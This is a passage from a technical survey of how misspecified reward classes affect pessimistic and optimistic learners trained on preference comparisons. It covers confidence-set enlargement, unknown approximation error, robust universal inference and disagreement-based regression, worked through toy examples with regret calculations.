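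For general function classes, Chan and colleagues keep every function whose squared distance from the least-squares fit, summed over past queries, is below a threshold. Misspecification adds 8ε² per query to that threshold, or about 2.8ε to the root mean square distance. The resulting regret grows in proportion to the number of queries. For linear rewards with d features, it is of order ε√d per query, up to logarithmic factors, so with 100 features an error of ε can lead to a loss of about 10ε per query. Chan and colleagues call this loss high and show that, in general, no algorithm avoids it over long horizons.

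*Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Surprise Bound* (Zhu, Wang and Lee, 2023) uses a cruder enlargement for problems with several steps. Over T steps, it adds a term proportional to Tε to the squared radius, whereas Chan and colleagues add one proportional to Tε². The regret per step is then of order √ε instead of ε. For ε = 0.01, that is 0.1 instead of 0.01, before other factors. Bounding the cross product of approximation error and noise by its largest possible value always produces a term of this size. In the slack derived above, the same bound would replace the fluctuation term of order ε√n with one of order nε.

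Li and Yang split the radius into a statistical part and a bias part and choose it so that the set contains the best approximator with high probability. They require that approximator to be accurate only on average, so the optimistic value is no longer an upper bound everywhere, and they prove optimism only on average. The containment argument for comparisons allows a similar relaxation. To keep a particular reward in the version space, the expected part of the slack needs to cover only that reward's average squared margin error on the data. But η still requires the uniform bound, because the chosen policy may produce responses that the data rarely contain.

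The same construction of the set works for both optimism and pessimism, because whether the set contains a good approximator does not depend on how the learner uses the set. The regret analysis does not carry over directly. An optimistic learner uses the good approximator to avoid undervaluing the best policy, and relies on the new data it collects to correct overestimates of the policy it chose. A pessimistic learner with a fixed dataset uses the good approximator to limit overestimates of its chosen policy, and needs the existing data to cover the comparison policy. This is why the online bounds contain a measure of how long a learner using the class can keep being surprised by new data, while the offline bounds above contain C(π†).

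### A smaller floor under a KL penalty

The floor can be much smaller when the objective subtracts a KL penalty with weight w. Hong and colleagues add the misspecification level directly to an optimistic bonus. For an approximation error of ε in the rewards, which they observe directly, their total regret over T rounds is of order

(d·log(NT/δ) + Tε²)/w,

where N is the number of functions in the class and d now measures its complexity. The lasting cost per round is of order ε²/w, not a multiple of ε. With a penalty, the optimal policy changes smoothly with the reward, so a small error in the reward has only a second-order effect on the objective.

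Their proof bounds the loss in each round by a squared error averaged under the learner's own policy. This works online, where the same policy collects the next observation. Offline, when we turn the bonus into a penalty, the error is instead averaged under the policy we want to match. This step is again a derivation.

Suppose the learner has a reward f that never exceeds r*, with both measured relative to the reference policy's average reward on the same prompt. Let g = r* − f, which is never negative, and let π_f be the optimal policy for f with the KL penalty. On each prompt, its loss on the penalized objective is exactly

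w·log E[e^(g/w)] − E[g],

with both averages taken over responses from π_f. Now tilt π_f gradually towards responses with larger g, until it becomes the true optimal policy π*. The average of g² rises throughout, so it is largest under π*, and a second-order expansion gives

loss ≤ (average of g² under π*)/(2w).

Only the optimal policy needs good coverage, and the floor is quadratic.

A suitable f is the lowest advantage over the reference policy that any member of the enlarged ellipsoid assigns to a response, minus ε. Then g is at most 2ε + 2β_ε·s, where s is the length, in the penalty's norm, of the difference between the response's feature vector and the reference policy's average feature vector on that prompt. With unlimited data, small margins, s = 1, ε = 0.01 and w = 0.2, g is at most about 0.04 and the loss is at most 0.004, while the linear bound from the previous subsections is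 0.04. The two bounds are equal at ε = 0.1, so the quadratic bound helps only when the errors are small compared with w.

### Results for offline comparisons

None of these papers proves a regret bound for a pessimistic learner that has only offline comparisons and a misspecified reward class. Hong and colleagues leave preference feedback to future work. The bounds above for the version space and the ellipsoid therefore combine known steps but are not published theorems.

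Latham and Moharrami study a similar setting. They learn from offline comparisons by two groups of annotators and maximize one group's reward while guaranteeing the other group a minimum reward. Their confidence bounds assume that both rewards are linear in known features. They note that under misspecification the bounds would also have to cover approximation error, which need not shrink with more preference data, but they do not derive the extra term. Part of their analysis works with any uniform bound on the reward error, including one that covers approximation error.

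Li, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, allow for approximation error with preference data, and wrote that no earlier work had studied RLHF in the unrealizable setting. But they only estimate the value of one given policy, so they don't need a confidence set to guard against an optimizer finding a policy that the reward overestimates. They also assume that the true reward is smooth, and they use a larger neural network when they have more data. A larger network can approximate a smooth reward more closely, so their approximation error shrinks as the dataset grows, whereas ε in the bounds above stays the same because the class is fixed.

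## When the enlarged set is too wide, or its size is unknown

Enlarging the confidence set by the approximation error ε keeps the lower bounds loose even with unlimited data, and it requires choosing a value for ε. The enlarged set may be too wide to favour any policy, or it may be the wrong size because the chosen ε is wrong. As before, calculations without a named source are short derivations.

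### When the penalty exceeds the advantage

For the ellipsoid, a policy's LCB is its fitted advantage over the reference policy minus a penalty. The penalty is the radius times the coverage factor

s(π) = √(u(π)ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹u(π)),

where u(π) is the average feature vector of π's responses minus that of the reference policy's responses. The set is vacuous for π if the penalty is at least as large as the fitted advantage, so that LCB(π) ≤ 0. If this holds for every policy, the reference policy has the highest LCB, which is 0, and the learner falls back on it. The promise of being no worse than the reference then holds trivially. The regret against any better policy is that policy's whole advantage, as if nobody had collected the comparisons.

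This fallback to the reference policy depends on subtracting the reference policy's value. Suppose the reward is a weight times the length of a response in pages, and the data allow any weight from −0.4 to 0.6. Without a reference, the worst-case value of a response with p pages is −0.4p, so the learner picks the shortest response available. If the feature is instead the number of pages short of ten, with the weight's sign flipped, every margin stays the same. But the worst-case value becomes −0.6(10 − p) for responses of up to ten pages, and the learner picks a ten-page response. The choice therefore depends on an arbitrary convention. If the learner subtracts the value of a two-page reference response, every other length has a negative LCB under both conventions, and the learner stays with two pages.

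Latham and Moharrami encounter the same problem with the minimum reward they guarantee to one group of annotators. They note that measuring this minimum against a baseline policy would avoid the problem, but that is a different constraint.

### Widths that more data does not reduce

With unlimited data, the statistical part of the radius vanishes and the permanent penalty ε·s(π)/(4γ) remains. The coverage factor is rarely small when there are many features. Since Σ is the average of zzᵀ over the comparisons, the average of zᵀΣ⁻¹z is d, the number of features. A typical pair of responses therefore has a coverage factor of about √d, even in well-spread data. A policy that differs from the reference in the same way on every prompt can easily have a factor this large. If the differences vary between prompts, they partly cancel in u(π) and the factor is smaller.

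With 100 features, s(π) = 10 and ε = 0.05, the permanent penalty depends on the largest margin that the class allows:

| Largest margin | Permanent penalty | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 7.1 | 1.9 |

No fitted advantage can exceed the largest margin. If that margin is 4, the penalty of 7.1 makes the set vacuous for every policy with this coverage, whatever the annotators choose. If the margin is 1, a policy needs a fitted advantage above 0.64, which means winning about 65% of comparisons with the reference if the advantage is the same on every prompt. The learner can recognize an advantage of 0.1 only if ε is below 0.008. Even the finer calculation from the derivation of the enlarged radius, used in the last column, gives a penalty of 1.9, nearly half the largest possible advantage.

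The factor √d also appears in the loss that misspecification makes unavoidable for online learners, according to *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (2021), so it is not just a loose bound. Changing the shape of the set does not help, because approximation error can shift the fitted weights in any direction. The box-shaped set from *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets* would have to enclose a whole ball of possible shifts, so its permanent penalty would be at least as large as the ball's.

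The permanent penalty is larger in poorly covered directions. Suppose only one comparison in a thousand varies a certain feature, by one unit and independently of the other features. A policy that changes this feature by one unit has a coverage factor of about 32 and a permanent penalty of about 2, even though no margin exceeds 1. Latham and Moharrami make the related point that data from a policy that gives every response some probability may still have poor coverage.

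The version space has the same weakness with rare responses, because its slack limits only the total misfit, which may fall entirely on one type. In the toy problem, ε = 0.1 and type A makes up 4% of comparisons. A reward that is right about type B can be wrong by at least 0.5 about type A and stay in the set at every sample size, because 0.04 × 0.5² = 0.1². For a type that makes up 0.1% of comparisons, the tolerated error is more than 3.

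A set that is too wide can make the learner ignore clear evidence. Suppose type A is truly worth +0.4, and the class lets the reward of each type vary freely. About 40,000 of a million comparisons include type A, which wins 59.9% of them, with a standard error of about 0.25 percentage points, so type A clearly beats the reference. But if the learner still allows for an ε of 0.1, its set contains rewards that value type A at −0.1, so it stays with the reference and gives up 0.4.

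### Guessing too low or too high

In practice the learner doesn't know the true ε, so it has to assume some value e. In the original toy problem, the flat reward falls behind by about 0.00043 per comparison, while the slack grows by e²/8 per comparison plus a term of order √n. In the long run, the set keeps the flat reward only if e is above about 0.059. With e = 0.05, half the true error, the average deficit passes the slack at about 530,000 comparisons instead of 11,600. The learner then switches to type A and loses 0.1 as before.

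Guessing e too high is just as permanent a mistake. In the variant where type A is worth +0.4, the class is correct and the right value of e is 0, but any e above about 0.08 keeps the learner at the reference for good.

One response is to leave the set as it is and accept a weaker guarantee. *Model Selection in Batch Policy Optimization* (Lee, Tucker and colleagues, 2021) bounds the regret of an ordinary pessimistic learner with linear rewards and an unknown approximation error. The bound is the sum of the usual penalty at the comparison policy and the average error of the best-fitting reward under both the comparison policy and the chosen policy. Running the algorithm doesn't require knowing ε, but the error under the chosen policy is essentially η again. Lee and colleagues observe that earlier theory mostly avoided the issue by assuming a correct class or a known approximation error.

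### Errors that the data cannot reveal

Enough comparisons will expose any misfit on the responses they include, but they are not enough to estimate ε, which is the largest error on any pair of responses, including pairs that never occur in the data.

The padded-answer example shows how serious this is. All comparisons are between the short and the informative answer, and a reward of 1 per extra page fits them exactly. Consider two worlds:

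| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 0 | 0 |
| Informative answer | 1 | 1 |
| Padded answer | 2 | −0.5 |
| ε | 0 | 1.25 |
| Best choice | Padded | Informative |

The comparisons have the same distribution in both worlds. In World 1 the class is correct, so under the standard guarantee for the ellipsoid, regret against the padded answer shrinks to zero. Any learner that meets this guarantee must also give the padded answer in World 2, where its regret is 1.5. A learner that gives the padded answer 40% of the time and the informative answer otherwise has a regret of 0.6 in both worlds, and no other strategy has a smaller worst-case regret.

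*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves a similar result for data that an adversary has partly altered. Suppose 10% of the observations concern one option, with an average reward of 0.75, and the rest concern another, with an average of 0.5. The first option is better if the data are clean. But if the adversary can alter 5% of all observations, it could have altered half of those on the first option, whose true average might be only 0.25. A learner whose loss vanishes on clean data still has to choose the first option. The paper proves that, without full coverage, any such learner loses at least 1/2 on some problem with probability at least 1/4, even if it knows how much of the data the adversary would alter and is unsure only whether it did.

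Altered data and a wrong class are different problems, since misspecification can leave every observation intact, as in World 2. In both cases, though, the obstacle is that two explanations of the same dataset call for different policies. The same paper shows that the learner doesn't need to know the level of corruption if the data cover every feature direction. That condition is demanding, and the paper's bound is informative only if the altered fraction of the data is smaller than the smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance, which is at most 1/d for d features. With 100 features, the altered fraction must be less than 1%. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye and Yang, 2023) requires coverage of only a single policy, but assumes that the learner knows the total amount of corruption.

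### Adapting by collecting new data

Online learners can often do nearly as well without knowing ε, because they see what happens when they act on a wrong guess. Li and Yang's meta-algorithm starts with an assumed error of 1 and halves it in each epoch. An epoch with assumed error e runs for 1/e² episodes, so the epoch for 1/32 runs for 1,024. After each epoch, the algorithm compares the average reward with that of the previous epoch. The two stay close while the assumed error is above the true error. If they differ by more than a constant times e, the algorithm stops halving and uses the previous epoch's policy from then on. Its regret is of the same order as if the error were known.

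With only a fixed dataset, the learner can compute a policy for each guess but cannot apply the stopping rule, because the rule depends on the rewards those policies actually earn. Replacing these with predictions from the fitted reward would make the test depend on the model that is in doubt.

Other online methods use the same kind of feedback. The method in *Bypassing the Simulator* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2023) enlarges an exploration bonus when the misspecification level ε is known, and otherwise combines several learners using a standard technique. In both cases, its regret over T rounds with d features is of order d²√T + √d·εT, up to logarithmic factors. The method in *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles* (Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey, 2021) returns to a safe policy when there is evidence that misspecification is increasing regret. A pessimistic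 learner with a vacuous set also returns to a safe policy, but because of the assumed ε rather than evidence of harm.

Adaptation is harder when the learner must give a final answer and stop. *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) studies how to find every option whose value is within a chosen tolerance ε of the best. Its basic guarantee holds only if 2L√d is smaller than the gap between the cut-off and the nearest option on either side, where L is the largest deviation from a linear model and d is the number of features. With 100 features and a gap of 0.5, L must be below 0.025. At L = 0.02, subtracting 2L√d from the gap leaves only 0.1, and the main term in the bound on the number of samples is 25 times what it would be for a correct model.

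If L is known, adding L√d to the confidence radius brings the number of sampling rounds back to that of a correct model. If L is unknown, Li and colleagues argue informally, without a theorem, that no improvement is possible, because knowing only that a model is wrong amounts to having no model. This does not contradict the online results, because a learner that keeps acting can use the rewards it observes to correct its errors. A learner that certifies an answer, as an offline pessimistic learner does, needs to know how far to trust its model. The offline learner also can't choose what to sample, which is how Li and colleagues can keep every coverage factor near √d.

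A more modest approach is to fix a tolerance in advance. *Interactive Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2023) studies classifiers that request labels for the examples they are unsure about. The method keeps a larger set of candidate functions than it would need for a correct class, so that it never eliminates a good approximator. It doesn't take the misspecification level as an input, but its guarantee applies only if that level is no larger than the target accuracy. Requesting labels requires interaction, but a guarantee with this kind of condition also works offline. A set built for an assumed error e has all the properties of the enlarged set if the true ε is at most e. If ε is larger, there is no guarantee.

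### Checks on a fixed dataset

A natural check is to fit a richer class to the same comparisons and see whether it predicts held-out choices better. In the toy problem, a class with a free value for each type would eventually beat the spiked reward by 0.0008 in log-likelihood per comparison. The standard deviation of this difference is 0.04, so it takes about 23,000 held-out comparisons to put the average difference three standard errors above zero. *Misspecified Linear Bandits* (Ghosh, 2017) builds such a check into an online algorithm, which tests whether rewards are linear and, if not, switches to estimating each option separately. The test works if the deviations are spread over many options. Ghosh also shows that when only a few options deviate, any algorithm with optimal regret under exact linearity can incur regret proportional to the number of rounds.

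A larger class can fit better and still have a larger permanent penalty. Going from 100 features to 400 doubles √d, so the penalty shrinks only if ε falls by more than half. Supervised learners can use held-out data to balance approximation error against the complexity of the class. Lee and colleagues prove that no method with a fixed dataset can, in general, choose among linear classes in a way that balances approximation error, complexity and coverage. Ignoring any one of the three makes near-optimal selection possible.

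The richer class is more useful for its lower bounds than for its fit. In the padded-answer example, suppose we add a feature for padding, with an unknown weight between −W and W. No comparison includes a padded answer, so the fit does not improve and a likelihood-based test detects no problem. But the padded answer's LCB falls from 2 to 2 − W, and if W is larger than 1, the learner switches to the informative answer. This change is a warning that the original choice relied on extrapolation, though it doesn't show that the extrapolation was wrong. The check also requires someone to identify padding as a possible feature beforehand.

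Breaking down the held-out likelihood by type of response can reveal errors that don't show in the total. The spiked reward fits the toy comparisons better overall, but on those with type A it does worse than the flat one by about 0.019 per comparison. Establishing this at three standard deviations takes about 1,600 held-out comparisons with type A, or 40,000 in all. It is sensible to group responses by how much more often they appear under the new policy than in the data, because errors on the responses with the largest increase affect the policy's value most. The likelihood can't be computed for groups with no comparisons, but those groups are worth reporting.

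The last check is to recompute the policy for a range of assumed errors and plot how the choice changes. In the padded-answer example with unlimited data, let the set contain every θ within e of the fitted value 1. The LCB is 1 − e for the informative answer and 2(1 − e) for the padded one. The learner therefore gives the padded answer for every e below 1 and the short answer for every e above 1. It never prefers the informative answer, which is the best one in World 2.

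The curve is the same in both worlds, so it cannot identify the right e. It does guarantee that if the true ε is at most e, the padded answer beats the short one by at least 2(1 − e) − e, which is positive for e below 2/3. The decision is therefore safe if the class is wrong by less than 2/3 on every margin. In World 2 the class is wrong by 1.25, and a few comparisons including the padded answer would have shown that the fitted reward overrates it.

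## Sets that keep a good approximator without a uniform enlargement

Enlarging the confidence set by ε works, but it loosens every lower bound, including those for policies on which the class makes no error. Some methods leave ε out of the set's size and aim to cover the best-fitting reward reliably. Another changes the loss so that it no longer disadvantages the uniformly best reward. As before, calculations without a named source are short derivations.

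### Covering the best-fitting reward

Likelihood-based sets can exclude the best-fitting reward. Park, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2025) give a coin-flip example in *Robust Universal Inference For Misspecified Models*. In terms of comparisons, suppose a response beats the reference very slightly more than half the time, and the class has two rewards, which predict that it wins 25% and 75% of the time. The 75% reward fits slightly better. Universal inference, described earlier, fits a pilot estimate to half of the data and tests every reward against it on the other half. The pilot is the 25% reward about half the time. In about half of those cases, the 75% reward happens to fit the second half much worse than the pilot does, so the set excludes it. The set therefore excludes the best fit in roughly a quarter of samples, instead of the intended 5%.

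Park and colleagues keep the split but test a different hypothesis, that a candidate reward fits the population at least as well as the pilot does. They keep every candidate for which the test does not reject this hypothesis. The best-fitting reward satisfies it for any pilot, so a test with a 5% error rate excludes that reward at most 5% of the time. The argument does not require the class to be correct or convex.

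When fit is measured by KL divergence, the test statistic is the pilot's average log-likelihood advantage over the candidate on the n₀ held-out comparisons. The test rejects the candidate if this advantage exceeds 1.645·s/√n₀, where s is the standard deviation of the advantage per comparison. Adding a little random noise keeps s away from zero when the candidate nearly equals the pilot. Universal inference rejects when the advantage exceeds 3.0/n₀. It fails in the example because this threshold shrinks faster than the sampling noise.

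The 5% error rate is approximate and needs large samples. If the log-likelihood ratios always lie in an interval of length B, as they do when rewards are bounded, Hoeffding's inequality gives a threshold that works at any sample size, B·√(3.0/(2n₀)). (The paper defines B as the largest deviation from the mean, and with that definition the threshold should be twice as large.)

*Locally minimax optimal confidence sets for the best model* (2025) uses a similar split to find the best item in a finite list, which suits a finite reward class. *Honest Inference for Stochastic Optimization* (2025) treats estimators that minimize a general loss. *On the Precise Asymptotics of Universal Inference* (2025) shows that when the model is correct, the original method's nominal 95% set covers the truth at least 99.28% of the time in large samples. When the model is wrong, coverage can be too low, exactly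 as intended, or far too high.

### Choosing the slack by resampling

The bootstrap method of Spokoiny and Zhilova uses all the data for both fitting and testing. It multiplies each observation's log-likelihood by a random weight with mean 1 and variance 1, refits the model, and records how much higher the reweighted log-likelihood is at the new fit than at the original one. The slack is the 95th percentile of these gaps over many repetitions. In the earlier example where answers differ by one or four pages, the usual slack of 1.92 is too small. A bootstrap slack would approach about 5.4 in large samples, which restores 95% coverage.

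The theory requires p³/n to be small, where p is the number of parameters. Its general error bound is a constant times (p³/n)^(1/8). Even for ten parameters and a million comparisons, this is 0.42 times the constant. Spokoiny and Zhilova acknowledge that the condition may require a huge sample, but the errors in their simulations look much smaller than the bound. For 50 observations from a correct linear model with ten parameters, a nominal 95% set covered the target 95.0% of the time using normally distributed weights, but only 82.7% using exponential weights.

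A badly wrong model can make the bootstrap set too large if the analysis treats the compared pairs as fixed. At the best fit, the errors in the choice probabilities cancel in the slope of the total log-likelihood. The bootstrap's random weights disturb this cancellation, which adds variation that new samples with the same pairs would not have. The excess disappears if the pairs are independent draws from one distribution, because the mix of pairs then varies between samples too.

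### Reliable coverage of a misleading reward

In the toy problem, the best-fitting reward is the spiked one, so all these methods keep the reward that misleads the learner. If the learner uses half of the comparisons for the pilot and half for the test, then in a typical sample the relative-fit test rejects the flat reward at about 140,000 comparisons in total, or about 4 million with the Hoeffding threshold. A version space with a slack of 5 excluded the flat reward at about 11,600, so the new sets delay the error. But once they reject the flat reward, the learner again has only the spiked reward and switches to type A.

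Park and colleagues prove that, under regularity conditions, the excess divergence of every member of their set shrinks to zero as the data grow. A confidence set for the best fit should have this property, but the problem remains because the set must eventually exclude any reward that fits strictly worse.

They also consider targets other than the KL projection, because tiny changes in the data distribution can move that projection a long way. For example, suppose an outcome has a very small but positive chance and the class contains only the predictions 0 and 1/2. The KL projection is 1/2, because a prediction of 0 rules out something that can happen. Bounded rewards never predict 0, so this problem is less serious for them. A more robust target would also make matters worse in the toy problem. Total variation distance, for example, averages the absolute errors in the predicted choice probabilities,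 which are 2.5 percentage points for the flat reward and only 0.4 for the spiked one. The spiked reward's lead is larger than under KL divergence because a robust distance gives less weight to large errors on rare comparisons, which are the errors that an optimizer exploits.

For such distances, Park and colleagues can usually guarantee only that, with high probability, their set contains at least one member whose distance from the truth is at most ν times the smallest possible. The factor ν is about 2.4 for the Hellinger distance, which compares square roots of probabilities, and 3 for total variation. Both toy rewards are within a factor of 2.4 of the best in Hellinger distance, so a set containing only the spiked reward would satisfy the guarantee. If an upper bound on the smallest distance is known, one can cover the best member itself by adding everything within ν + 1 times that bound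 of the set, which is again a uniform enlargement.

### Comparing functions only where they disagree

Amortila and colleagues aim at the uniformly best function instead. In their regression setting, the learner sees a noisy score y for each input x, such as a rating of a single response. Their method, disagreement-based regression, ignores the many slight improvements that let a function with a large local error win under least squares. It picks the function f that minimizes

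max over g of (1/n)·Σᵢ W(xᵢ)·[(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² − (g(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²],

where W(x) is 1 if f(x) and g(x) differ by at least τ, and 0 otherwise. In other words, f competes against every other function g in the class, and each contest counts only the inputs on which the two clearly disagree.

The threshold is τ = 3ε, where ε is now the largest error of the uniformly best function f̄. Wherever another function f differs from f̄ by at least τ, f has an error of at least τ − ε = 2ε, while f̄ has an error of at most ε. So f̄ has the smaller squared error on all these inputs. The non-negativity lemma bounds the average gap for any τ ≥ 2ε. Counting only inputs where the two functions differ by at least τ, the expected squared error of f over the data distribution exceeds that of f̄ by at least τ² − 2τε times the probability of such an input.

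The larger threshold of 3ε also keeps the sampling noise small. With this threshold, f's error is at least twice that of f̄ wherever they disagree, so the variance of the contest is at most 12 times its expected value. The noise is therefore small when the expected value is small, and the statistical error shrinks as 1/n instead of 1/√n.

Let D be the largest ratio of the test density to the training density. The expected squared error on the test distribution is at most

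17ε² + a term of order D·log(M/δ)/n,

where M is the number of functions in the class. The 16 in 17 = 16 + 1 comes from inputs on which the learned function is wrong by less than τ + ε = 4ε. The new bound improves on the Dε² of least squares only if D exceeds 17, but density ratios are often much larger. The KL penalty considered earlier allowed a ratio of 148. With a threshold of 2ε, the factor falls from 17 to 10, at the price of a statistical term that shrinks only as 1/√n. The best possible factor is unknown.

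Simpler methods do not work as well. Choosing the function with the smallest maximum deviation from the observed scores fails when those scores are noisy. If 25% of annotators approve of a response and two candidates predict 25% and 50%, their largest deviations are 0.75 and 0.5, so this method chooses the wrong candidate. Averaging good and bad functions helps only partly. In the two-function construction with D = 100, it leaves a squared error of about 30ε², compared with 100ε² for least squares.

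### A confidence set from the same contests

A pessimistic learner needs a set, not a single function. Amortila and colleagues use a set of near-winners in one of their proofs and a similar version space in an optimistic online algorithm, but they don't use either for pessimism. The following derivation does. For rewards and scores between 0 and 1, keep

{ f in the class : f loses no contest by more than 40·log(M/δ)/(3n) }.

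"Losing by" an amount means that the average in the objective above equals that amount. With probability at least 1 − δ, two things hold at once:

1. The set contains f̄. On average f̄ loses no contest, and the concentration lemma limits what chance can add to exactly this slack.
2. Every member f is accurate except on a small share of the data. Since f̄ is among its opponents, f loses to f̄ by at most the slack, and the same lemma turns this into a limit on how often f can be wrong by 4ε or more.

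The first fact bounds η, the overestimation of the chosen policy, by ε, whichever policy the optimizer selects. The second bounds the width at the comparison policy π†. Because the learner observes scores, absolute values are available and no reference policy is needed. The regret of the pessimistic policy is then at most

5ε + 8·√(D·log(M/δ)/n),

where D is the density ratio between π† and the data. The chosen policy's density ratio does not appear, and neither does a factor of √D in front of ε. The slack shrinks as 1/n, as it would for a correct class. The misspecification enters only through the threshold τ.

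In the toy problem, suppose that annotators score single responses and that type A again makes up 4% of the data. (Adding 0.5 to every reward puts them all between 0 and 1.) With ε = 0.1, the threshold is 0.3. The flat and spiked rewards differ by 0.5 on type A and by 0.1 on type B, so only type A exceeds the threshold and counts in the comparison. On type A, the flat reward's squared error is 0.01 and the spiked reward's is 0.16. Averaged over all the data, this difference is 0.04 × 0.15 = 0.006, which exceeds the slack after about 8,200 scores when δ = 0.05. The set then keeps the flat reward and excludes the spiked one, the reverse of what happens in an ordinary version space.

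The method also works well on the class of all weighted averages of the two rewards, where ε is 0.067 and τ is 0.2. With unlimited data, the set keeps exactly those averages that give the spiked reward a weight from 0 to 0.4. In each of these, type A scores no higher than the reference response, so the learner has no reason to switch.

### From scores to comparisons

Amortila and colleagues analyse squared loss and leave other losses to future work. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025) adapts their analysis to active learning, where the learner chooses which examples to label. There seems to be no published version for preference comparisons.

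The theorem still applies to comparisons if the learner replaces the likelihood with squared error on the choices. Let x be a pair of responses, let y be 1 if the annotator prefers the first response and 0 otherwise, and let each reward predict the probability σ(margin). The mean of y is then the true choice probability, and both y and the predictions lie between 0 and 1. The uniformly best reward again has a largest margin error of ε, so its predicted probabilities are off by at most ε/4 and the threshold becomes 3ε/4.

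To return to margins, divide probability errors by γ, the smallest slope of σ over the margins involved. With values measured against the reference policy, the regret is at most

(1 + 1/γ)·ε + (8/γ)·√(D·log(M/δ)/n),

where D now compares pairs, with one response from π† and one from π₀, to the pairs in the data. The enlarged version space had a floor of (1 + 0.71·C(π†)/γ)·ε, and the coverage coefficient C(π†) can be as large as √D. If it is 5, the filtered set's floor is more than three times lower. But if the class is simple and the coefficient is 1, as it is for type A in the toy problem, the enlarged set has the slightly better bound.

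For the toy comparisons, the threshold is 7.5 percentage points. The two rewards differ by 12.4 points on type A and 2.5 points on type B, so again only type A counts. The slack is now large relative to the signal, so the spiked reward typically drops out only after about 130,000 comparisons. The learner stays with the reference policy while both rewards are in the set, and continues to do so afterwards because the flat reward remains, so the policy no longer gets worse with more data.

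### What the filter requires

For each candidate reward, the learner has to find the competing reward that beats it most clearly, using a filter that switches on and off abruptly. Amortila and colleagues write that the method does not appear to be computationally tractable. It is easy to run with two rewards but infeasible, at least in this form, with a large neural network.

The filter also needs data on the comparison policy's responses. If D is infinite, the statistical term never shrinks. Amortila and colleagues cite lower bounds showing that, with only feature-space coverage, no method with a reasonable sample size can in general avoid amplifying ε by the square root of the coverage measure. In the padded-answer example, no data distinguish padding from information, and ε is 1.25. With unlimited scores of informative answers, the filtered set contains all values of θ, the reward per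 extra page, from −0.875 to 2.875, while the enlarged ellipsoid ran only from −0.25 to 2.25. Both sets contain the uniformly best value and make the learner choose the short answer, so the filter has no advantage here.

The right threshold τ depends on ε, which may be unknown. Too large a threshold is safe but raises the floor, since members may then be wrong by up to τ + ε on every response. Amortila and colleagues show how to choose τ from the data. They form the set of near-winners for each τ on a grid of powers of two, find the smallest τ whose set shares a member with the sets for all larger thresholds, and return any function in that intersection. Since f̄ is in every set with τ ≥ 3ε, the chosen τ is at most the first grid value that is at least 3ε. The returned function therefore also belongs to the set for that grid value, and has nearly the same guarantee as if ε were known.

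This procedure does not get around the earlier result that a fixed dataset cannot reveal ε, because it may stop at a threshold below 3ε, and the resulting intersection may not contain f̄. All members of the intersection are accurate on responses that the data represent well, which is enough for prediction when the density ratio is bounded. A pessimistic learner that used this intersection would have a bound on η only if the data also covered the policy it chose. The padded answer shows what can happen without that coverage, since in that example a reward of 1 per page wins every contest on the data at every threshold.

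### Errors that shrink near the best action

An ordinary confidence set sometimes works well even when no reward in the class is correct. Under the gap-proportional condition introduced earlier, some reward in the class is wrong about each response by at most ρ times that response's gap to the best one. Liu and colleagues prove that LinUCB, the standard optimistic algorithm for linear bandits, keeps this reward in its confidence ellipsoid even though the radius has no term for misspecification.

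The proof uses the regret in past rounds to bound the regret in the next. Errors in past rounds shift the fitted weights, and the squared size of this shift contributes at most 4dρ² times the sum of squared regrets so far. The ellipsoid's radius limits those regrets. If ρ is small enough, the shift takes up at most half of the allowed squared distance, and the argument carries over to the next round. This condition is demanding, since with ten features, a trillion rounds and all scale constants set to 1, ρ must be below about 0.0025. The other algorithm, which eliminates actions in phases, allows about 0.02.

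Part of this argument works offline if the learner observes rewards and its set contains the gap-proportional reward. That reward overestimates the chosen policy's value by at most ρ times the policy's regret. So η has the same bound, and the regret against the optimal policy is at most the set's width at the optimal policy divided by 1 − ρ. If values are relative to a reference policy, the bound on η also includes ρ times the reference policy's regret.

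The difficulty is keeping that reward in the set. An online learner's sum of squared regrets grows slowly because its choices improve, but the regrets in a fixed dataset depend on the responses people collected and don't shrink. By the projection argument for the enlarged ellipsoid, the radius needs to increase by up to ρ times the root mean square regret in the data, which is small if most of the responses are nearly optimal.

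In the toy data, among weighted averages of flat and spiked, a weight of 0.25 on the spiked reward satisfies the condition with ρ = 0.25. The root mean square gap is 0.29, because 96% of the responses are of type B, so the addition could be 0.074, which is more than the 0.067 that a uniform enlargement needs. Without any enlargement, the offline learner settles on a weight near 0.59 and permanently chooses type A. An online learner might make the same mistake at first. But each time it tried type A, it would receive a score below that of the reference, and the fit would move towards a weight of 0.2, where type A has its correct value. The learner would then return to the reference response.

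### Deliberately small sets

Online learners can even succeed with sets that usually exclude the truth. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and colleagues (2026), in *Does LinUCB Need Valid Confidence Sets?*, replace LinUCB's usual radius β with an arbitrary fixed width a > 0. If the set of available actions has a smoothly curved boundary, like a ball, the regret over T rounds is at most of order

((a² + β²)/a)·√(dT),

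up to very slowly growing factors and a constant for the shape. A width of β/10 makes this bound about five times larger than a width of β does, but the average regret per round still goes to zero. In their experiments on the unit ball, the regret grew at about the predicted rate even when the ellipsoids excluded the true weights in most rounds.

Exploration replaces validity here. On a curved action set, even a small bonus for uncertainty tilts the chosen action slightly towards the directions the learner has explored least. After t rounds, the amount of data in the least explored direction is at least proportional to √t, so the estimation error shrinks in every direction. Corners break this mechanism, because a small change in the bonus may not change the chosen action at all. Ben Yahmed and colleagues show that on a two-dimensional polygon, regret grows in proportion to T with constant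 probability if the width is too small.

The theorem assumes that the reward is truly linear, so the sets are invalid because they are too small, not because the class is wrong. Even with a correct class, the result does not transfer to offline pessimism. If the learner uses width a instead of β, its lower bound can overestimate the chosen policy's value by (β − a)·s(π̂), where s(π̂) is the policy's coverage factor. An optimistic learner that picks a poorly covered action collects data there, which reduces s, but an offline pessimistic learner collects no new data, so s stays the same.

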